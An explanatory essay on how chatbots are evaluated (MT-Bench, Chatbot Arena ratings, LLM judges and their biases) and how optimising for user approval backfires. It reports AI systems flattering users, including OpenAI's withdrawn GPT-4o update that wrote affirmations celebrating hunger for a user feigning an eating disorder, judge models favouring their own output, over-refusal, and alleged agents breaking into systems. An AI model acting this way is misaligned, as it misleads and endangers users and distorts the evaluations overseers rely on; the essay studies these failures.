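MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories that range from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. In one question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, the model must find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, then find an x that makes f(x) equal 0. Since f(2) is 0, a correct first answer already provides a solution for the second turn.

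Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS launched in May 2023, lets the public set the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces LMSYS to a collaboration between Berkeley and four other universities. A visitor to the site types any prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. LMSYS also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its developer by name.

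*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on the site by January 2024. The site is now a company called Arena, which reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users in 2026. Others have copied the format for specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) collects votes on data analysis reports and lists earlier adaptations for code completion and for questions about scientific literature.

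Fresh questions from users make the test harder to saturate or prepare for than a fixed list would. But conversations in the 2024 data averaged only 1.3 turns, so most votes concerned a single exchange. MT-Bench is the better test of conversation in that respect, although it has far fewer questions.

### How votes become ratings

A simple percentage of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each language model a single rating R. If models A and B meet and the voter picks a winner, the probability that it is A is:

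P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A's rating is 100 points higher. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. The probability is 1/1.56, so A should win about 64% of decided votes. Equal ratings give 50%, a 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are conventions that make the numbers resemble chess ratings. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial, reproduces Arena code that uses both. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the probabilities the same.

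A computer finds the ratings by searching for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on the same principle, but a reward model scores individual answers, while Arena rates each language model as a whole.

The method can also predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that preferences form a consistent order, which judges of machine translation often failed to produce. Chiang and colleagues point out that they can still calculate valid margins of error when the assumption is wrong. But if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of single ratings can represent all three results.

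Arena at first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game according to how far the result differed from the prediction. Recent games therefore count for more, which makes sense for people, whose skill changes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023) explained the change to Bradley-Terry ratings. Most of the models were fixed and LMSYS had a record of every vote, so it could count old and new votes equally and get more stable ratings. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

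The method assumes that models don't change, so LMSYS also began to rate versions of the same product separately. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June version 1152, a gap that predicts the older version would win 57% of decided votes. At first, LMSYS could not rule out that a change in users or their questions might have caused the gap, so it put the March version back online to collect new votes.

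Ranks can make small differences look large. In the Arena rankings for 16–22 November 2026, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. By the formula, voters choosing between these two should prefer Gemini about 53% of the time. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another, so voters should be almost evenly split between any two of them.

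*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of one Arena dataset, changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, and without those defeats it overtook another version of GPT-4. The researchers had searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and the top two models were almost tied. A few votes may decide first place even when the ratings are broadly right.

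### Do voters judge well?

Arena's voters are unpaid and anonymous, and they can vote without checking anything. To test their judgement, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge some of the same answers without knowing which models had written them. The students spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the voters on 73% to 83% of pairs, depending on the student and the models, and with each other on 79% to 90%.

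Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the public's votes against a small Llama 2 model, but 87% and 89% of the two students' votes. Careless voting therefore seems to make models look closer in quality than they are, without changing which one comes out ahead.

Voters' standards have also risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. It also rose when the study tracked the same voters, identified by network address, and when it controlled for the language and difficulty of the prompts. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share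 showed no trend in 2024.

This is a good argument for comparisons. If Arena had asked for marks out of ten, unchanged models would have appeared to get worse. But comparisons show only which model people prefer, not whether they find either one good enough. Chen and colleagues calculate that the average model of August 2024 would have beaten the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time, but across the whole site, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period as at the beginning.

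### Language models as judges

Live votes are too slow and expensive for testing every small change to a model. Zheng and colleagues proposed using a strong language model as the judge instead. In the simplest version, a program gives GPT-4 a question and two answers and asks it to consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 writes a short explanation, then names a winner or declares a tie. It can also mark one answer at a time from 1 to 10, which is how the researchers produced the MT-Bench scores above. Comparing n models requires judging n(n − 1)/2 pairs for each question, so marking single answers takes far fewer judgments as n grows. However, the researchers expected marks to change more than comparisons if the judge model changes.

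To test whether such a judge agrees with people, they had six models answer all 80 MT-Bench questions and recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. On first-turn answers, when both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and guessing would give 33%.

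The 85% figure excludes cases in which GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts when the answers were swapped, because the researchers counted these as ties. It also depends on how different the models are. Agreement was about 70% for closely matched pairs and almost 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the choices were easy. A developer comparing two versions of one model usually faces harder choices.

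Agreement between people is also a modest standard, since it measures how much they differ, not how often they are right. When Zheng and colleagues showed the experts GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing with them, the experts found the reasons sensible in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

### Biases and repairs

To test whether the order of the answers affects a judge's verdict, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed the judge the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early version of Anthropic's Claude in 24%, even though the instructions told the judges to avoid this bias. Claude favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. The test was severe, because people can't always tell such similar answers apart either.

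Researchers can correct for the effect of answer order by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if it picks the same answer both times. A cheaper alternative is to choose the order at random, so that neither model benefits over many comparisons. Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgements raised its consistency to 77.5%, but quadrupled the cost. Zheng and colleagues also warned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

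GPT-4 can make mistakes when it grades mathematics. In one test question, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One model answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and wrote the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When the researchers gave it the same problem on its own, it got $280, so the answers it was grading had misled it.

In 20 trials on math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. When told to solve the problem before judging, it still failed 6 times, often by copying the mistake in the answer it was judging. The best fix was to have GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate session and then give it that solution as a reference. This cut the failures to 3, but it can only help with problems the judge can solve.

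A model used as a judge may favour its own answers. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude's won about 25% more often when Claude was the judge. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought their data were too limited to establish a bias, because one can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews later work and reports that judges do recognise and favour their own output, partly because they favour text that seems familiar.

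If so, GPT-4 may have favored Vicuna, which was trained on conversations with another OpenAI model. This can't account for the whole gap between Vicuna and LLaMA, since the human experts' votes produced win rates close to the judges'. But it is a reason not to rely on a judge model for close comparisons between models related to it and other models.

**Length.** To test whether judges reward padding, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. GPT-3.5 praised one padded answer, about how cells use genetic information, for its "more comprehensive explanation".

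### Correcting for length and style

GPT-4 did well on padded lists, but length could still affect its judgments. AlpacaEval, another popular test, has a version of GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline, also a version of GPT-4. The baseline's own score is 50%, because it would tie with itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that this baseline model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

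Their correction starts by fitting a formula to the judge's past decisions:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model effect + length effect + question effect)

Here σ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities in InstructGPT's reward model. The model effect measures how much better or worse the model is than the baseline, and the question effect accounts for some requests being harder than others. The length effect grows with the difference in length between the two answers, but levels off when the difference is large. Dubois and colleagues then set the length effect to zero and recalculate the score to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

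After this correction, the same two instructions gave scores of 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF. The correction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one small model's corrected score still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the answer length specified in its instructions.

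Dubois and colleagues argued that the new scores were better because they correlated more closely with Chatbot Arena's ranking (0.98, up from 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order). Arena's voters also like long answers, though, which weakens this evidence. Four months later, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes. It added an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley-Terry calculation. The difference in length is measured relative to the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

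Length had about eight times as much influence as lists, the next strongest feature. The table shows how some models' ranks changed after the correction for all four features.

| Model | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Several small models had apparently ranked higher partly because of how they presented their answers. LMSYS acknowledged that a longer answer may also be a better one, for example because it explains each step of a solution, so the correction may remove some real quality along with the padding. Separating the effect of length from that of quality would require an experiment that varied length while keeping the content the same, but LMSYS had only analysed existing votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* has since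 extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, with the same limitation.

### Does style outweigh substance?

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues looked for biases beyond length. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of an older version of GPT-4. They had the judge give an overall verdict and separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. Across four judges, models' style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

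These correlations can't establish that the judges cared most about style, since a judge that likes an answer may give it high marks for everything. In a more informative second experiment, Feuer and colleagues took the highest-scoring model's answers, changed them all in the same way and had a judge score them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
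| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The researchers altered the facts by hand, for instance by changing a claim that something is always true to a claim that it never is. They had a language model make the other changes and instructed it to keep every factual claim. A rude but correct answer lowered the model's score far more than a polite answer with a serious mistake.

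Feuer and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, as the judge in this experiment. It may have missed many of the factual errors, while sarcasm is easy to notice. The result therefore doesn't show that judges give facts little weight, but either way, the score would mislead a developer who relies on it. Human voters who don't check facts can miss errors too.

They also compared rankings of eight leading models. The rankings from two conventional benchmark collections, HELM and LiveBench, had a correlation of 0.94, and those from Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 0.81. Correlations across the two pairs were only 0.40 to 0.68. These numbers are rough because they are based on only eight models, but they fit the gap between MMLU and MT-Bench that Zheng and colleagues had found a year earlier.

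More recent work suggests that the gap comes partly from how benchmarks combine their results. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used reward models to simulate people's preferences among more than 4,000 language models. For pairs of models with at least 70 billion parameters, the ordinary average of five benchmarks predicted which one a reward model would rate as more helpful only 54% of the time, and 48% of the time with another reward model. They then gave more weight to the questions that had best predicted preferences among smaller models, which raised the figures to 78% and 62%. Some benchmark questions therefore appear to help predict which assistants people will like, though simulated preferences may differ from those of actual users.

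### How reliable are judges now?

Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but their reliability still depends heavily on the question, and they do best with narrow ones. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, judges checked responses against a list of criteria. They agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of items, about as often as the two reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted factual answers into three categories and matched human graders 90% to 93% of the time.

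Agreement is lower on broader questions, both between AI judges and people and among people themselves. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and human experts choose the better of two AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. This is an impressive result for GPT-5.5, but the study had only ten pairs of reports, so the model's true rate of agreement with experts could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Because the experts often disagreed, it is also unclear whose choices a better judge would match.

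Language models are less reliable judges in medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared them with specialists who had judged answers to doctors' real questions. The models usually agreed with the specialists about which system was best but not about the order of the rest. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. A panel of several model judges did worse, at −0.07, which is effectively no correlation. Combining judges cancels out their individual errors but not the errors they share. The models' judgments also showed larger differences between the systems than the specialists' did.

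A model used as a judge can give consistent marks that are still wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models mark 300 answers three times each. One gave the same mark all three times for 97% of the answers and the other for 92%, but their marks correlated with the average human mark at only 0.28 and 0.34. The nine human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly. Both models were old and weak by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about the best models. They still matter to anyone who uses a cheap judge and treats consistent scores as a sign of accuracy.

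Researchers have not settled on a new standard for how much agreement is enough. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, still compares its judges with the 63% and 81% agreement that Zheng and colleagues measured among people in 2023. Those figures came from six early chatbots' answers to MT-Bench questions, and there is no reason to expect people to agree equally often about how to comfort someone.

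### What a single score leaves out

In a conference slide for *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". But satisfaction has many causes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their method merges accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number, and LMArena now lists tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance among the components of a preference. An accurate but dull model can therefore get the same rating as a charming but careless one. Someone who wants help with a tax return should weigh those qualities differently from someone who wants a bedtime story.

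Separate ratings for different kinds of prompt help with this. In August 2024, when LMSYS counted only votes on hard prompts and corrected for style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared first place. In MT-Bench, Vicuna-13B won 40% of its contests against the other models in writing but only 18% in mathematics, where it is harder to hide a lack of ability behind a fluent style.

Other qualities hardly affect the score. People vote soon after reading an answer, before they can find out whether the advice works. They also can't take into account an error they don't notice, even if it matters more than anything else in the answer. Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be enthusiasts and researchers, whose prompts may not reflect what companies or specialists need.

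Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study "largely neglects safety", although they considered honesty and harmlessness crucial for an assistant. They thought the judge could assess both if given different instructions. Chiang and colleagues said Chatbot Arena also neglected safety, and saw a need for a parallel system to assess it. Voters can also penalize a model for refusing a request. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined contests between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed GPT-4o mini's high rank partly to its neat lists and partly to Claude refusing slightly too often. The Bradley-Terry formula counts a vote against a refusal like any other loss, even if the request was dangerous.

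## What goes wrong when developers optimise for users' approval?

Developers can learn from people's votes which chatbot they prefer. But developers also train their models to win these votes, which makes the votes less informative. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

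Raters may approve of an answer because it is better or only because it looks better. They notice its tone, length and layout at once, but may need several minutes of research to find out whether it is true. Suppose they catch one factual error in five but always mark down a hesitant tone. Training a model to sound confident will then raise its score more reliably than training it to be accurate.

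### Copying ChatGPT's manner

In early 2023 many developers tried to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. The makers of Vicuna, one of these imitations, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, drawn from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online and about 37,000 other ChatGPT answers.

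In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, 71 crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were pleasantly surprised until they tried the imitations on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning text | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
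| ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 factual questions | 22 | 27 |

After training on the broad mix, the models were less accurate than before any fine-tuning, but they imitated ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine learning method improves on another, the best imitation model copied ChatGPT's opening overview, list of differences and closing summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

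Adding more conversations hardly changed the ratings, but starting from a larger model improved both the ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should build better base models instead of copying ChatGPT's answers.

Imitation can sometimes add knowledge, as Vicuna's higher MMLU scores showed. But the crowdworkers failed to notice what the models lacked, which is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings. The study may have made this failure more likely by leaving out programming questions, which crowdworkers could not reliably judge.

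### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much a confident tone hides factual errors. They gave several models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if it were unfamiliar. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

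| Style of answer | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles for accuracy in reverse order, rating the assertive answers highest when these contained the most errors. Caution did not make the models more knowledgeable, but the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers admit that their checks were not strictly unbiased, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points. The crowdworkers' haste is a more likely cause. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, which suggests that many spent less than three minutes on each pair.

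In a separate experiment, one group marked ten kinds of error in a set of answers and another rated the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's text lowered it much less. A model trained on such ratings would often score higher by guessing than by admitting that it can't answer.

Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that raters reward confidence or that good answers sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar ratings. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

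### Agreeing with the user

Another way to please people is to agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. All five were consistently sycophantic, meaning they matched the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

To find out whether human feedback was responsible, Sharma and colleagues labelled the features of answers in an existing collection of human comparisons and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. People were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Reward models, which learn from raters' poor judgements as well as their good ones, also sometimes gave the sycophantic answer a higher score. Selecting answers for high reward-model scores sometimes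 made them less truthful.

More recent measurements suggest that the bias in the data is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found only slightly more flattery and validation in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets. The review's own analysis took into account whether the user was right, since agreeing with a correct statement is not sycophancy. In votes from Chatbot Arena and two other collections, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

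Preference data therefore favours flattery in some cases but not others, depending on the subject, how open the user is to correction and how the raters worked. Even a slight preference for flattery can matter, though, because reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly. A developer who gives users' approval more weight may turn a small bias in the data into an obvious fault in the model.

### Publishing only the best score

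A developer can also get a higher rating without improving a model, by testing it several times and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* investigated this on Chatbot Arena, using data from 2 million votes and covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that Arena let some companies test unreleased models under disguised names and withhold the scores they did not like. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta in Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

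Every rating includes some luck, because it depends on which users, prompts and opponents a model happens to meet. Imagine two identical models with a true rating of 1200, each of which has an equal chance of scoring 10 points too high or 10 too low. A developer who tests one of them gets 1200 on average. A developer who tests both and publishes the higher score gets 1190 only if both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1210 otherwise. The average is now 1205, although neither model has improved. In general, if R₁ to R_N are the ratings of N equally good variants:

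E[max(R₁, …, R_N)] > E[R₁]

E again stands for an average. The inequality holds whenever there are at least two variants and their ratings involve some chance. The Bradley-Terry method cannot correct for this because it treats the published score as an ordinary measurement instead of the highest of several.

The researchers tried it on the real site with their own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

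They also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but report it inconsistently. They give about 100 points for the best of ten variants in their summary, while in their detailed account they give about 50 points for the best of twenty. The difference matters because a 100-point lead would win 64% of decided votes and a 50-point lead 57%.

The test with identical copies helps show how much of a gain could be luck. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If this is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The best of ten identical models would then score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points. That is enough to gain several places in a crowded ranking, but much less than 50 or 100 points. Larger gains require variants that differ in how much voters like them.

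Choosing the version people prefer is a normal part of product development. It becomes misleading if that version suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users, or if only some companies can choose this way.

### Llama 4 and the organisers' reply

Both problems had come up a few weeks earlier. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second. That rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, as it acknowledged in small print. The version people could download was different. Arena's organisers said Meta should have made this clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, in which many of its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. They then tested the public version, which came 32nd.

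Llama 4's fall from 2nd to 32nd came from a difference between two versions of the model, which suggests that tuning for voters can move a model much further up the table than luck can. Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, but the fall does not depend on whether that allegation is true.

Companies whose models appear in more contests also receive more of the public's prompts, which they can use for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka.

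To test how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena text. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks hardly improved, so the model had mostly got better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's users ask in the way they like.

The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its rivals. They asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

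Arena's organisers replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it made no sense to list scores for models the public could not use. They objected in particular to the simulation, comparing it to the claim that basketball's best shooter is merely lucky because all players are equally skilled. This is a fair objection to treating the whole gain as an illusion, but it does not explain why two identical models ranked four places apart.

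The organisers had already tightened their rules after the Llama 4 dispute so that others could reproduce the results. After the paper came out, they promised a new method for deciding how often each model appears, but did not agree to publish the withheld scores.

Paid experts do not necessarily solve the problem, because some companies both sell training data to developers and rank the developers' models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) simulated two such companies, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of their experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies against each other on 805 requests. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, almost an even split. Claude chose the copy trained on Claude's answers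 61% of the time, a lead of about 80 rating points. Neither judge had inside knowledge of the test or a reason to cheat. Human experts may be less partial to their own style, but a developer who buys training data from the company that ranks its models could gain in the same way.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and millions of people could see that it was flattering them. OpenAI had already updated the model's personality and helpfulness several times since its release in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also tried to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating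 hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published principles, and whether users like them. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also aimed to make better use of more recent data and of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations.

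Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the button data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI made this early assessment a week after the release, and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

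The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Automatic tests of its abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model, judging by their button presses, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Under OpenAI's own principles, models were supposed to avoid sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

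The company therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' unease, and it chose the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call". The user trial could not have shown whether the testers were right to be uneasy, because a model that flatters people will do well in a test of whether they like it. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

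By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Simon Willison found that post "relatively thin" but preferred the longer one of 2 May, which reminded him of the reports that engineers write after a system failure (Willison, 2025).

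In the second post, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. It said it could now block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if user trials went well. It also admitted that it had not focused enough on how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. These users have the most to lose from a model that always agrees with them, and their thumbs-up may be the least reliable guide to whether it has helped.

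### The protests over GPT-5

About three and a half months after the failed update, OpenAI learned that many users were attached to GPT-4o. When it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend or confidant. Others complained that the new model was curt or had disrupted their work. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He later called the sudden removal a mistake and said that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer.

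GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own tests. With web search, its answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Some of the people who protested may have missed the sycophancy that OpenAI had been trying to remove.

The protests are an imperfect test of this. A fault in the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 made it seem less capable on its first day, and anyone whose carefully written prompts stopped working had good reason to complain. The protesters were also a small, self-selected group of ChatGPT users. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, although most users could not choose it because they had no subscription.

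People can become attached to a model for reasons that have little to do with how accurate or useful it is. An average satisfaction score also doesn't show how strongly a minority feels, because a few people who depend on a chatbot for company have little effect on the average, whether or not the model is good for them.

### The states' lawsuits

By 2026 prosecutors were treating sycophancy as possible consumer deception. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage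 suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and raise concerns about AI agents that broke into computer systems.

The states treat the flattery and imitated emotion of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company wanted to manipulate users, keep them engaged and make them dependent. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. Florida, which had sued in June, alleged a financial motive. ArcaMax reports that its complaint says longer conversations give OpenAI more data and make users more likely to buy a subscription.

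According to PPC Land, Florida's complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o and presents sycophancy as a deliberate feature of the model. OpenAI's account supports only part of this. The company confirms that it trained on users' approval and released the update despite some testers' doubts, because the people who tried it liked it, but it describes an oversight. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but public ridicule gave it a reason to do that whatever its original aims, so the withdrawal does not settle whether the sycophancy was deliberate either.

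Florida's complaint also cites a weaker piece of evidence, a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The right answer to many questions is yes, so the ratio means little unless someone also checks which answers were right.

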